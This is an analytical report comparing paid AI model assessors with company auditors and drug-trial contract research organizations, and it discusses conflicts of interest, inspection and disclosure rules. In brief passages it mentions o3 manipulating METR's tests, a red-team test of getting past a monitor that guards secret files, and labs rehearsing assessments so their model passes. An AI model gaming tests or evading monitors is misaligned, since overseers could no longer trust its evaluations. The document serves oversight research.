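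Francis sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000 as evidence on its proposal to ban auditors from consulting for their audit clients. Francis's letter argued that dependence on large clients did not make auditors lenient, though it acknowledged that the paper had not studied consulting. (Francis held a professorship named after KPMG, another of the Big Five.)

*Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found that companies that paid their auditors more for other services were no less likely to receive going-concern reports. Audit fees and total fees made no difference either. Another study that year, by Richard Frankel, Marilyn Johnson and Karen Nelson, linked consulting fees to larger accruals, but later researchers disputed its methods.

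A study can find no effect even when one exists. *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* suggests that going-concern reports and accruals may be too crude to detect impaired independence. Few companies are close enough to failure to need a going-concern report, and an auditor can do a client many favors smaller than withholding one.

Some studies have found that auditors were lenient with important clients. *Has SOX enhanced non-Big 4 auditors' ability to deal with client pressure* (Kao, Li and Zhang, 2013) examined American audit firms outside the Big Four. Third-tier firms allowed important clients more abnormal accruals before Sarbanes-Oxley but not afterwards, while second-tier firms did not do so in either period.

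From 1995 to 2000, individual auditors in China were more likely to give clean opinions to their more important clients, according to *Client importance, institutional improvements, and audit quality in China*. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes made the country friendlier to investors, they were less likely to do so.

In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi found that partners in China did worse work for important clients, as measured by audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor requires before the company publishes its accounts. The public never sees these adjustments. By contrast, *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner* found that partners were stricter with important clients on going-concern reports and accruals, both of which outsiders can see or calculate. Auditors may be careful where others can check them and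 more accommodating in private. This is only a guess, because the two studies differ in other ways too, but if true it would be worrying for AI assessment, where labs and assessors settle much of the report in private.

### Liability, inspection and reputation

Auditors seem to resist important clients best where leniency could seriously harm the auditors themselves. Big American firms have famous names to protect and can face enormous lawsuits. Reynolds and Francis pointed out that a claim for a tenth of General Motors' market value would have exceeded the annual worldwide revenue of any Big Five firm. The small American firms that gave in to clients before 2002 had less reputation to lose, and no public inspector checked their work. In China, the leniency disappeared as the law began to protect investors better.

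It is hard to tell which of these pressures matters most, because Sarbanes-Oxley introduced inspections, new penalties and a consulting ban at almost the same time, while other firms were still frightened by Andersen's collapse. Fear of lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. Researchers who studied private companies in Norway, where auditors run little risk of being sued, found no leniency toward clients that paid high fees.

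Some of the improvement may also have been temporary. *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?* (Li, 2009) found no link between a client's importance and going-concern reports in 2001, but by 2003 auditors had become stricter with important clients. *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity* (Kao, Li and Zhang) extended the comparison to 2011 and found little link after 2003. The researchers concluded that the extra strictness was probably a reaction to public scrutiny, though auditors didn't become lenient when the scrutiny faded.

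Most AI assessors resemble the small American auditors of the 1990s more than the Big Four. Few are well known outside their field, no public inspector reads their working papers, and no investor or victim seems to have sued one over a lenient report. METR's reputation makes it a partial exception.

### Bias without corrupt intent

An auditor can soften a report without meaning to. In *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study how people make decisions, argued that unconscious bias causes more bad audits than deliberate corruption. People who want a particular answer tend to accept evidence for it quickly and look for faults in evidence against it, so they can reach that answer while sincerely believing they were fair.

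In one experiment, participants read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale. Some played the seller's auditor and others the buyer's. The researchers then asked participants for their private opinion of the company's true value and promised a reward for coming close to the judgment of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave higher values than the buyers' auditors, even though exaggerating cost them money. Participants had apparently come to believe the values that suited their side.

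Professional auditors also showed this bias. The researchers gave 139 of them five ambiguous accounting cases, asking half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them and the other half to imagine working for an outside business that dealt with the company. Those who imagined being hired by the company were on average 30% more likely to decide that its accounts followed the rules. They received no fee from the company and had never met its managers, so a real client might have a stronger influence.

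A long relationship can strengthen the bias in two ways. As the auditor gets to know the managers, the harm a candid report would do to them feels more real than the harm a lenient report might do to strangers. The auditor also has more past decisions to defend. Someone who accepted a doubtful estimate last year can't easily reject a slightly worse one this year without admitting the earlier mistake. An AI assessor could face the same problem if it approved a lab's testing method for three models and then began to doubt it on the fourth.

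Bazerman and colleagues also argued that people are more biased when they endorse someone else's judgment than when they form their own. If so, assessors who review a lab's risk report need more protection than those who run their own tests.

Penalties work less well on people who don't know they are being lenient. The break-even calculation for softening a report assumes that the assessor weighs the gain against the chance of discovery, but someone who believes a mild report is accurate doesn't weigh them. Social pressure from a group may help. In an experiment published in 2002, the accounting researcher Ronald King found that the bias disappeared when participants playing auditors belonged to groups that pressured them to follow group norms. An assessor's colleagues could provide this pressure if they had no contact with the lab, but embedded colleagues who are friendly with the same staff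 might not.

### What each rule achieves

Regulators have tried to limit both deliberate and unconscious leniency, mostly without changing who pays:

| Measure | Rule for company auditors | Nearest equivalent for AI assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consulting ban | The US bans bookkeeping, systems design and several other services for audit clients; the EU also caps fees for permitted services at 70% of audit fees | A voluntary condition proposed by the AI Evaluator Forum |
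| Partner rotation | The lead partner must leave after five years in the US, and after at most seven in the EU | None known |
| Firm rotation | EU only: normally ten years, with longer terms possible in some countries | None known |
| Independent audit committee | It appoints, pays and oversees the auditor | Board committees under the White House accord receive the auditor's reports; the accord doesn't require them to choose the auditor |
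| Public inspection | A public body examines samples of the auditor's work | None |

The consulting ban changed what auditors sell to their clients, but its effect on their reports is unclear. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz studied companies that had to correct their accounts in the years before the ban. These companies had not bought significantly more systems design or internal auditing from their auditors than other companies had. Companies that bought tax advice made fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned useful things from the work. The best argument for a ban is that it stops firms from auditing their own work, as Andersen did, and gives them less business to lose by being candid. The equivalent for AI assessors would be a ban on testing monitoring tools that they had sold to the lab.

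Partner rotation puts an audit under a new partner who has no friendships with the client or past decisions to protect. Clive Lennox, Xi Wu and Tianyu Zhang found in 2014 that Chinese auditors required more corrections in a partner's last year before mandatory rotation, and again in the new partner's first year. The increase in the last year suggests that partners become stricter when they know a successor will soon read their files. US evidence is weaker. One study found that companies discovered more past errors after a partner changed but did not make fewer new ones. An AI assessor with enough experienced staff could copy this rule cheaply, since it could change the lead researcher for each lab without ending the contract.

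Rotating the whole firm has a clearer drawback. A study of Italy, which required rotation decades before the EU did, found that the quality of audited earnings was lower in a new firm's first three years than later. New auditors need time to learn the business. AI assessors could spend much of their time with a lab learning, because labs replace their models and tools so quickly. There may also be no suitable replacement. Even the world's largest companies mostly choose among four audit firms, and a lab that needs specific expertise may have only one or two options.

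Independent audit committees seem to protect auditors who deliver bad news from losing the client. Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal found in 2003 that companies with more independent committees were less likely to dismiss an auditor after a new going-concern report. These companies may also be better run in other ways, which could explain part of the result. The committee must also use its power, and in interviews published in 2010, experienced auditors said that management often still decided which auditor to hire or dismiss, whatever the law required.

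The evidence for inspection is probably the strongest. Some countries long refused to let the American board inspect local firms that audited companies listed in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux compared these firms with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. The auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern reports, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls and allowed less manipulation of profits. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, but both groups of auditors were paid by their clients, and those clients were under the same American listing rules.

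### The American oversight board in 2026

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets most of its funding from a levy on companies and brokers. It must inspect the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years, and it publishes a report on each inspection. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision.

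The PCAOB survived with new leaders and less money. The SEC's chair pushed out the board's previous head in July 2025 and later appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY partner, according to *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026). He had spent 40 years at EY (PCAOB, 2026). The board's 2026 budget is $362 million, 9% lower than the year before, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *'A New Day at the PCAOB'*.

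Other changes are mixed. *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported in August that the board planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct* (Prickett, 2026) reports that the board created five specialist units in November to investigate misconduct. Logothetis also wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky audits. *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) reports that this could let the board inspect more audits, but it would also give the firms some influence over where inspectors look.

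Big Four audits have done much better in recent inspections. In 2022 and 2023, inspectors found that 26% of the Big Four audits they examined lacked enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. The figure fell to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* that PCAOB staff saw continued improvement in 2025 across a broad range of firms.

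George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the board for 12 years, doubts that better audits explain the whole fall. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the rate would have been 14% to 17% in 2025 if the earlier trend had continued. The odds that EY improved so much by chance are about 1 in 6,000. Audit firms see a draft of their inspection report and can ask the board to change it, and one law firm told them there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings successfully. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, with EY's last, while the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer suspects that the board may have removed findings after firms objected.

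Kramer admits that this is speculation, and the law keeps most of the process secret. Chance is an unlikely explanation, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether auditors improved, inspectors became more lenient, or firms won more disputes. A body that inspected AI assessors could avoid some of this doubt by publishing how many draft findings it dropped after an assessor objected, and why.

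## Contract research organizations and sponsored drug trials

A company chooses its auditor, but professional standards determine most of what the auditor must check. A drug company that pays for a clinical trial (the "sponsor") also chooses the research question, as an AI lab does when it commissions an assessment. The sponsor often hires a contract research organization (CRO) to run the trial.

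Sponsors can pay Medpace, an American CRO, to help plan a trial, find hospitals and patients, check the doctors' records, analyze the data and draft reports for regulators, according to the company's annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*). The sponsor decides which drug to test and what to compare it with, and it usually owns the data. In 2006 Peter Gøtzsche and colleagues published a study of 44 trials that companies had initiated in Denmark in the mid-1990s. In half of them, the protocol gave the sponsor ownership of the data, the right to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers mentioned these conditions.

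### How much CROs depend on their largest customers

CROs with publicly traded shares disclose the figures that AI vendors keep private:

| CRO and year | Largest customer's share of revenue | Share of larger groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ICON, 2012 | 18% | Top five: 48% |
| ICON, 2013 | 26% | Top five: 53% |
| ICON, 2014 | 31% | Top five: 53% |
| ICON, 2025 | 7.0% | Top five: 24.8%; top 25: 64.0% |
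| Medpace, 2025 | Below 10% | Top ten: 35.1% |

ICON, an Irish company, earned about $466 million from one unnamed customer in 2014. It attributed this concentration of revenue to long-term partnerships with sponsors. In 2021 it bought a large competitor, PRA Health Sciences, which brought in many more customers. If a candid report lowered the chance of renewal by 30 percentage points, softening a report for ICON's largest customer would have broken even at a 13% chance of discovery in 2014, but at only about 2% in 2025. This comparison is rough because the 2014 figure leaves out costs that clients reimburse. For an AI assessor with six equal customers, the break-even chance would be 6%.

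But a CRO with many customers can still lose money when a drug fails. Most of Medpace's clients can cancel a contract without cause on 30 days' notice, and both companies list "unexpected or undesired clinical results" among the reasons clients cancel. The sponsor may have a good reason to cancel, since patients shouldn't keep receiving a drug that doesn't work, but the CRO still loses the rest of the contract and probably any later trials of that drug. Medpace has also sometimes invested in its customers or in other drug companies, which gives it a more direct stake in their success.

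AI assessors have less to fear than CROs from reporting unfavorable results, because a lab that receives an unfavorable assessment still needs someone to test its next model. CROs also have a strong reason to be careful, since Medpace notes that clients can leave over poor data, and a sponsor may have to repeat a trial if a regulator rejects its data.

### Do trials favor their sponsors?

The best evidence on paid research concerns the sponsors. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

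Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). For example, if 60% of other studies had favorable results, about 76% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rated the evidence as moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions. The first ratio was similar in an earlier edition of the Cochrane review, at 1.24, according to AAFP's *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*.

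Lundh and colleagues checked whether the sponsored studies were badly run. They compared how researchers assigned patients to treatments, whether they kept track of patients, and whether they reported outcomes selectively, and found no difference between sponsored and other studies. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, or keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. Differences in these standard quality measures therefore can't explain why sponsored studies are more favorable. An AI assessment could likewise pass a technical review and still mislead.

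Some of the difference may come from which drugs are tested rather than from bias. Large trials are expensive, so companies reserve them for drugs that did well in earlier research, while a university may test an idea with worse odds. But this can't explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their own results less often than those of other studies. The same mismatch appears in animal research on statins. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reports favorable conclusions in 18 of 19 company-funded studies and 21 of 28 others, even though the others found larger benefits.

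Cochrane's search ended in early 2015, so the review reveals little about recent reforms. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, which is more current, found that results favored the sponsor in 92% of trials that companies funded alone and 80% of those they funded jointly with others. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for ordinary trials, because trials of successful treatments attract more citations.

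### Where the bias enters

A sponsor can bias a trial through the comparator, the treatment the new drug is tested against. It can choose a weak comparator, or give a strong one at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects. Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs in 2006 and found that 90% of the company-sponsored ones favored the sponsor's drug. Different companies' trials of the same two drugs could therefore reach opposite conclusions. Sponsors' selection of promising drugs can't explain such conflicting results, since two drugs can't each be better than the other.

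Researchers can also bias a trial's results by choosing which outcomes to emphasize. Suppose a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to help on any one measure, and researchers record ten unrelated measures. The chance that at least one looks favorable is about 40%, and a paper that presents that measure as the trial's main outcome will look convincing. Independent researchers do this too, which may be why Cochrane found no difference in selective reporting between sponsored and independent trials.

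The last opportunity comes after the trial, when a sponsor decides whether to publish. Publication bias is the tendency for favorable studies to be published more often than unfavorable ones. Erick Turner and colleagues measured it in 2008 by comparing journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had received all 74 trials. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published three as unfavorable and 11 in a form that made them look favorable, and 22 were not published. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

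Turner's group could count the unpublished trials because the FDA had a complete list. Outsiders have no such list of AI assessments, so they can't count the ones that labs never published.

### Fraud at Cetero and Synapse

The evidence on CROs themselves is thinner and comes largely from misconduct cases. Many involve bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic drug delivers the same amount of active ingredient to the body as the original.

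Cetero Research paid chemists at its Houston laboratory by the number of test runs they finished each day, and some doubled or tripled their income. Scientific American's *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market* describes how operators swapped quality-control samples between runs to avoid repeating failed ones. An FDA inspector, Patrick Stone, had visited the laboratory many times over a decade and sensed its records were too clean. But the fraud emerged only after employee Cashton Briscoe complained to the company in April 2009 and phoned the FDA that June.

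About 100 drugs had won approval at least partly on the basis of tests from the Cetero laboratory. The FDA withdrew none of them and refused to name them, saying the risk was low and it had seen no sign of harm. The FDA's European counterpart withdrew seven Cetero-tested drugs. Cetero's former lawyer blamed six dishonest chemists and said nobody had shown any result to be wrong. The pay scheme rewarded speed, so Cetero's case is weak evidence that CROs distort results to please sponsors.

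The FDA's cleanup is a more useful model for AI. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* required sponsors to redo the oldest studies but let them submit those from March 2008 to August 2009 with an independent audit. The sponsor could choose its own auditor or use the one Cetero had hired, so this was still a form of issuer-pays. However, the auditor had to follow a plan from the FDA and check all of Cetero's work on the study, and the sponsor had to submit the full report whatever the findings.

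The problems at Synapse Labs, a CRO in Pune, India, look more like softening results for a client's benefit. In a June 2024 letter, the FDA said Synapse had replaced valid test results for several volunteers with new ones without properly investigating why they differed, and that this had allowed a study to pass when it would otherwise have failed. Another study compared two iron products in four groups of volunteers. In the first three groups together, the generic delivered about 25% more iron than the original, which was too much to pass. In the fourth group it delivered 17% less, and the study passed when that group was included.

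Synapse replied that earlier inspections by the FDA and other regulators had not detected falsified data, and that sponsors and independent monitors had audited its quality system without reporting anything critical. It also argued that it had not needed to manipulate the data to pass. The FDA rejected these explanations, though its letter does not establish who changed the data or why. The FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* states that sponsors are responsible for their data even when a contractor produces it, but a sponsor has little commercial reason to question a passing result.

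The European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *CHMP List of questions* (2023) reports that Spanish inspectors had already found critical problems at Synapse in November 2020 and November 2022. The agency's committee then recommended suspending almost 400 generic medicines, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA committee recommends suspension of almost 400 medicines owing to flawed studies*. EMA's *Synapse* reports a binding decision in May 2024 and no evidence that the medicines had harmed anyone. In the United States, the FDA required sponsors to repeat the studies at another site and stopped recommending the affected generics as automatic substitutes for the originals, according to its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024).

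*Data Integrity and Data Quality Issues in Abbreviated New Drug Applications* (Ren, 2026) lists six CROs that the FDA publicly flagged between 2011 and 2025 and explains how the agency's reviewers catch them. Software searches the raw data for volunteers whose drug levels rise and fall in nearly identical ways. Reviewers also compare studies of the same drug from other laboratories. Studies at one site had passed with fewer volunteers than studies that failed elsewhere, and inspectors there found a notebook listing pairs of volunteers with matching results. Six is a small number in an industry of several hundred firms, but it includes only those the FDA caught.

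### How well the remedies worked

Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish a trial unless the researchers registered it before enrolling patients. The public entry states the treatments, the main outcome and the planned number of patients. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart trials funded by the US government and found that 57% of those published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 8% afterward, when researchers had to register their main outcomes. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because better standard care also made it harder for new treatments to show a benefit.

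Trial registration works only if someone compares the entry with the published paper, and journals that required registration did not reliably do this. In 2009 Sylvain Mathieu and colleagues checked 147 properly registered trials and found that in 31% the published main outcomes differed from the registered ones.

A 2007 US law also requires sponsors of many trials to post their results on a government website, usually within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre found in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of the trials due under the law, and on time or late for 64%. The FDA could fine late sponsors but had never done so. Companies did better than universities, probably because they had staff to handle the paperwork.

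Even so, reporting has improved. Turner and colleagues repeated their antidepressant study in 2022 with four newer drugs and found that journals had accurately reported seven of 15 unfavorable trials, up from three of 36 in the original study. Registration, the posting law and closer public attention may all have contributed.

Outsiders with access to raw data can find errors that a registry entry doesn't show. A 2001 paper reported that the antidepressant paroxetine was safe and effective for teenagers. Joanna Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the patient records in 2015 and found that it worked no better than a placebo and increased serious harms, including suicidal behavior. But among the 409 company-funded trials in the study of highly cited research, the data were available to others for only five, while the full protocol was available for 359. Trials with a public protocol were no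 less likely to favor the sponsor, which suggests that publishing a protocol does little to correct one that already favors the sponsor.

Regulators receive raw data, and fees from drug companies partly fund the FDA's review of it. The Synapse case suggests that regulators with this access can find problems that sponsors' audits miss, although in that case it took them years.

### A registry for AI assessments

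Labs and assessors could register an assessment before the assessor sees the model. For the earlier example of a monitor that should stop an AI agent from copying secret files, the entry might contain:

| Field | Example | What the lab could no longer do unnoticed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parties | The lab, the assessor and the date of the agreement | Drop an assessment after a bad result |
| Model | The version planned for release | Substitute a safer version |
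| Test | 300 attempts to get past the monitor | Stop while the results look good |
| Failure | Any secret file that leaves the network without an alarm | Redefine failure afterward |
| Threshold | More than three failures refute the lab's safety claim | Call any result acceptable |
| Reporting | Full report on launch day, whatever the result | Publish only good news |

Publishing some entries before the test would help attackers or let the lab train its model to pass. The assessor could deposit those details with a third party and publish them afterward, with proof that nobody had altered them. Assessors would also need freedom to explore, since METR might never have planned to check for the way o3 manipulated METR's tests. A report can include such discoveries if it labels them as unplanned.

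The registry would also need a rule requiring labs to publish every assessment they commission, with redactions where security requires them. A registry alone would show that a report was missing, but not what it had found. The drug trials also show that someone has to check compliance and penalize violations. Medical journals made registration normal by refusing to publish unregistered trials. Established assessors could similarly refuse unregistered work, though a lab could still hire a firm that accepted it.

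### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a lab may change its model or safeguards every week, so a registered test of one version may be irrelevant within days. Assessors could partly solve this by registering a standing test, repeating it on each major version, and logging every change with a date and a reason. But a fixed test becomes outdated as models improve, and a lab that knows it well can prepare for it.

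AI assessments are also much easier to rehearse than drug trials. A sponsor can't secretly run a large trial on patients to see whether the official one would succeed, because an ethics committee must approve it and hundreds of people would know. A lab can run a likely test on its own computers overnight and then register only the questions its model passes. Registering outside assessments would not reveal these rehearsals, so the lab would also have to disclose its internal results on the same questions or let the assessor choose questions the lab hadn't seen.

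The biggest difference is that a drug company needs a regulator's permission to sell its product. The FDA can demand the raw data, inspect the laboratory that produced them and refuse approval if the sponsor won't cooperate. An AI lab can sell a model without any regulator reading its assessor's raw results, so it could ignore a registry and still launch on schedule.

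## Whether disclosing a conflict reduces bias

A lab and its assessor can disclose a conflict of interest at almost no cost and without waiting for a regulator, so most rules on conflicts start with disclosure. Supporters say that readers who know a lab paid for a report can be more skeptical of its good news, and that assessors who must reveal the payment may take more care because they know readers will look for favoritism.

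Disclosure could increase bias. An assessor who has warned readers about a conflict may feel freer to be lenient, an effect psychologists call moral licensing. Or the assessor may soften the report further to offset the skepticism they expect from readers. If readers don't become skeptical enough to correct for this, they end up worse off than if they hadn't known about the conflict.

### Experiments with advisers

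Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested these predictions in an experiment published in 2005. Some participants, the estimators, guessed the value of the coins in several jars, which they saw briefly from a distance. They earned more for closer guesses. Other participants, the advisers, could examine the jars up close and gave each estimator a written suggestion. In one group, advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two groups, they earned more when the estimator guessed high, and in one of these the researchers told the estimators about this incentive.

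| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Difference | $2.27 | $3.35 | $6.02 |

Disclosure made estimators more skeptical, and they went $6.02 below the advice instead of $3.35. But advisers had raised their suggestions by $4.00, which more than offset the extra $2.67 discount. Disclosure increased advisers' earnings and reduced estimators' earnings.

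In 2011 the same researchers published four more studies that looked for the causes. They found evidence both that advisers exaggerated strategically to offset the expected skepticism and that disclosure gave them a moral license. Showing people the biased advice next to advice from someone without a conflict was a partial remedy, because it helped them discount the biased advice.

Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found in 2013 that disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In their six experiments, people chose between two lotteries after an adviser recommended the worse one, which would earn the adviser a bonus. People who learned about the bonus trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing meant denying the adviser the money. The pressure was weaker if a third party disclosed the conflict, or if people could choose in private or change their minds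 later.

In all these experiments, the advisers could not avoid their conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) instead let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the person they were advising. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to reject the incentive, and voluntary disclosure had a similar effect, apparently because advisers wanted to be able to say they had no conflict. Disclosure therefore helped by changing which incentives advisers accepted before they gave any advice.

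Other researchers have found limits to the backfiring effect. Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt reported in 2010 that it faded when participants gained experience and could build a reputation. Sah found in 2019 that in settings with a strong norm of putting the client first, such as medicine, disclosure reminded advisers of that norm and made their advice less biased.

### Doctors and peer reviewers

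Some of the best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from studies of doctors who take money from drug companies. Tong Guo, S. Sriram and Puneet Manchanda studied a 2009 Massachusetts law that required companies to disclose these payments. They compared doctors in counties along the state border with doctors just across it. After the law, Massachusetts doctors wrote fewer prescriptions for statins, antidepressants and antipsychotics, the three classes of drugs studied, which suggests they had begun to watch their own behavior. The study doesn't show whether patients were better off, because some of the prescriptions they no longer received may have been useful. An earlier study of similar laws in Maine and West Virginia found little or no effect on doctors' choice between branded and generic drugs.

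Expert readers do not reliably make the right adjustment either. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and stated funding. The 269 who replied were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when a company had funded the trial as when the government had. This difference was as large for well-designed trials as for poor ones.

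In a randomized trial at an emergency medicine journal, published in 2019, Leslie John and colleagues found the opposite problem, that disclosing conflicts had no detectable effect on peer reviewers' quality scores. They gave some reviewers the authors' full disclosures and withheld them from others. Across 1,480 manuscripts, reviewers who saw the disclosures gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who didn't gave 2.70. The reviewers may have thought they could judge the methods for themselves, since they had the complete manuscript and the doctors had only a summary.

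Loewenstein, Cass Sunstein and Russell Golman similarly concluded in a 2014 review of disclosure rules that disclosure often has little effect on the people who receive the information but a large effect, good or bad, on those who must provide it.

### Which results apply to AI assessment

| Condition | What researchers found | AI assessment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The adviser can avoid the conflict | Disclosure led advisers to avoid it | Often true of cash, rarely of the need for access |
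| The adviser can't avoid it | Disclosure made advice more biased | True of vendors that live on lab fees |
| Readers can compare independent advice | They discounted biased advice better | Rare, because few assessors answer the same question |
| Readers decide in private | They felt less pressure to follow the advice | Usually true of published reports |
| Advisers have a reputation to protect | The backfiring effect faded | Partly true, but mistakes rarely come to light |
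| The profession puts clients first | Disclosure reduced bias | Unclear, because the client could mean the lab or the public |

Disclosure should work best when an assessor can avoid the conflict. An organization that would be embarrassed to report a donation from a lab executive, for example, can refuse the donation. But an assessor can't test unreleased models without depending on the lab for access. Disclosing that dependence won't remove it, and could even make the assessor feel it has done enough about it.

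Readers who know that a lab paid for a report still don't know how much the assessor softened it. Suppose half of all lab-paid assessors make a danger look four points milder on a ten-point scale, and the other half report candidly. Readers who know only that a lab paid would do best, on average, to add two points to every rating. After that correction, the softened ratings would still be two points too low, and the candid ones would be two points too high. Candid assessors would also get no credit for their candor, so they would have less reason to stay candid.

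Expert readers could judge AI assessments better if, like the journal's reviewers, they had the evidence, but labs often redact much of it. A second assessment of the same model would probably help these readers more than a longer list of conflicts. The AI Evaluator Forum proposed something similar in its September letter, which urges labs to embed several organizations and let them say publicly where their conclusions differ.

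### The conflict rules assessors have adopted

The Forum's main standard is AEF-1, a December 2025 set of minimum conditions with a checklist that assessors can publish alongside their findings. Transluce, one of the assessors in OpenAI's pilots, founded and chairs the Forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Assessors therefore wrote AEF-1 for themselves, although they also know best how a lab can interfere.

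AEF-1 treats control more strictly than other conflicts. Under section 2.2, the company that provides the AI system must not have "organizational or financial control over the evaluator." Section 2.3 requires the assessor to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Section 2.4 requires it to disclose potential conflicts relevant to the assessment, and the checklist has specific questions on ties such as employment and shareholdings. An assessor with a serious conflict could therefore comply with section 2.4 by telling readers about it.

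METR's policy goes further by promising first to reduce conflicts where it can, and then to disclose the rest in its reports. To apply its reasonable-outsider test, METR's staff write down the full details of a conflict, including what the people concerned contributed to the assessment, and imagine how an outsider would react. The test is demanding and can cover conflicts it doesn't name, such as a friendship or a job offer. But research on unconscious bias in auditing suggests that insiders will tend to imagine a sympathetic reaction.

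Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated on 3 November 2026, allows it to accept money from labs, even for assessments, but requires it to publish each year the share of its revenue that comes from labs and their employees. Transluce had not done a paid assessment by that date. In 2025 it received nothing from the labs themselves, but 32% of its revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and another 6% from donations by OpenAI employees.

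Few assessors publish figures like these, which help readers judge possible bias. Transluce is now assessing OpenAI's alignment tests, and employees of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, gave it about five times as much as OpenAI's own employees did. If those donations influence its work on OpenAI at all, they are at least as likely to make it harsher as more lenient. Leniency would be a greater concern if Transluce assessed Anthropic. The donations came from individuals and were unrestricted, so they give Anthropic much less power over Transluce than a contract would, but the donors may well own Anthropic shares, whose value a bad report could reduce.

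Transluce's policy counts donors as lab employees only if they worked for the lab when they gave the money, so the published share would leave out a donation from someone who left last month with a large shareholding. Transluce is stricter with its own staff. Anyone who works for a lab, or has a significant financial interest in one directly or through a spouse or dependent, may not help assess that lab's models. When Transluce publishes results on a system, it also discloses any funding from the developer, the developer's immediate competitors or their employees.

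### Bak-Coleman's objections to AEF-1

When Joe Bak-Coleman criticized the Forum's funding in November, people involved in the project pointed to AEF-1. On 3 December, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that AEF-1 is full of loopholes. The standard is about 19 pages long and has 39 references, but it draws almost entirely on writing about AI and leaves out the large literature on conflicts of interest in other fields. As of 5 December, the Forum had published no known reply to this article.

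The most convincing objection is that the checklist's employment question covers only people working on the assessment who "simultaneously" work for the lab or its direct competitors. An evaluator who left the lab last month, recently finished consulting for it or is considering a job offer from it could truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually ask about a longer period. *PNAS*, for example, asks about interests from the 48 months before a paper was submitted.

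Two of Bak-Coleman's three examples involve people who had worked for OpenAI. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o. Neither example shows that the person was lenient, but a reader would still want to know about the earlier work. Someone who has left a lab may be loyal to it or angry with it, and either way will probably know where to look for problems.

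The third example is more serious. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was still "No," which was accurate. METR did tell its readers about the talks, since Bak-Coleman's source is the list of disclosures in METR's own report. The wording of section 2.4 also helps METR's case, because it covers any potential conflict relevant to the assessment, which surely includes job talks. The fault is in the specific question about simultaneous employment, because a less scrupulous assessor could answer it accurately and disclose nothing else.

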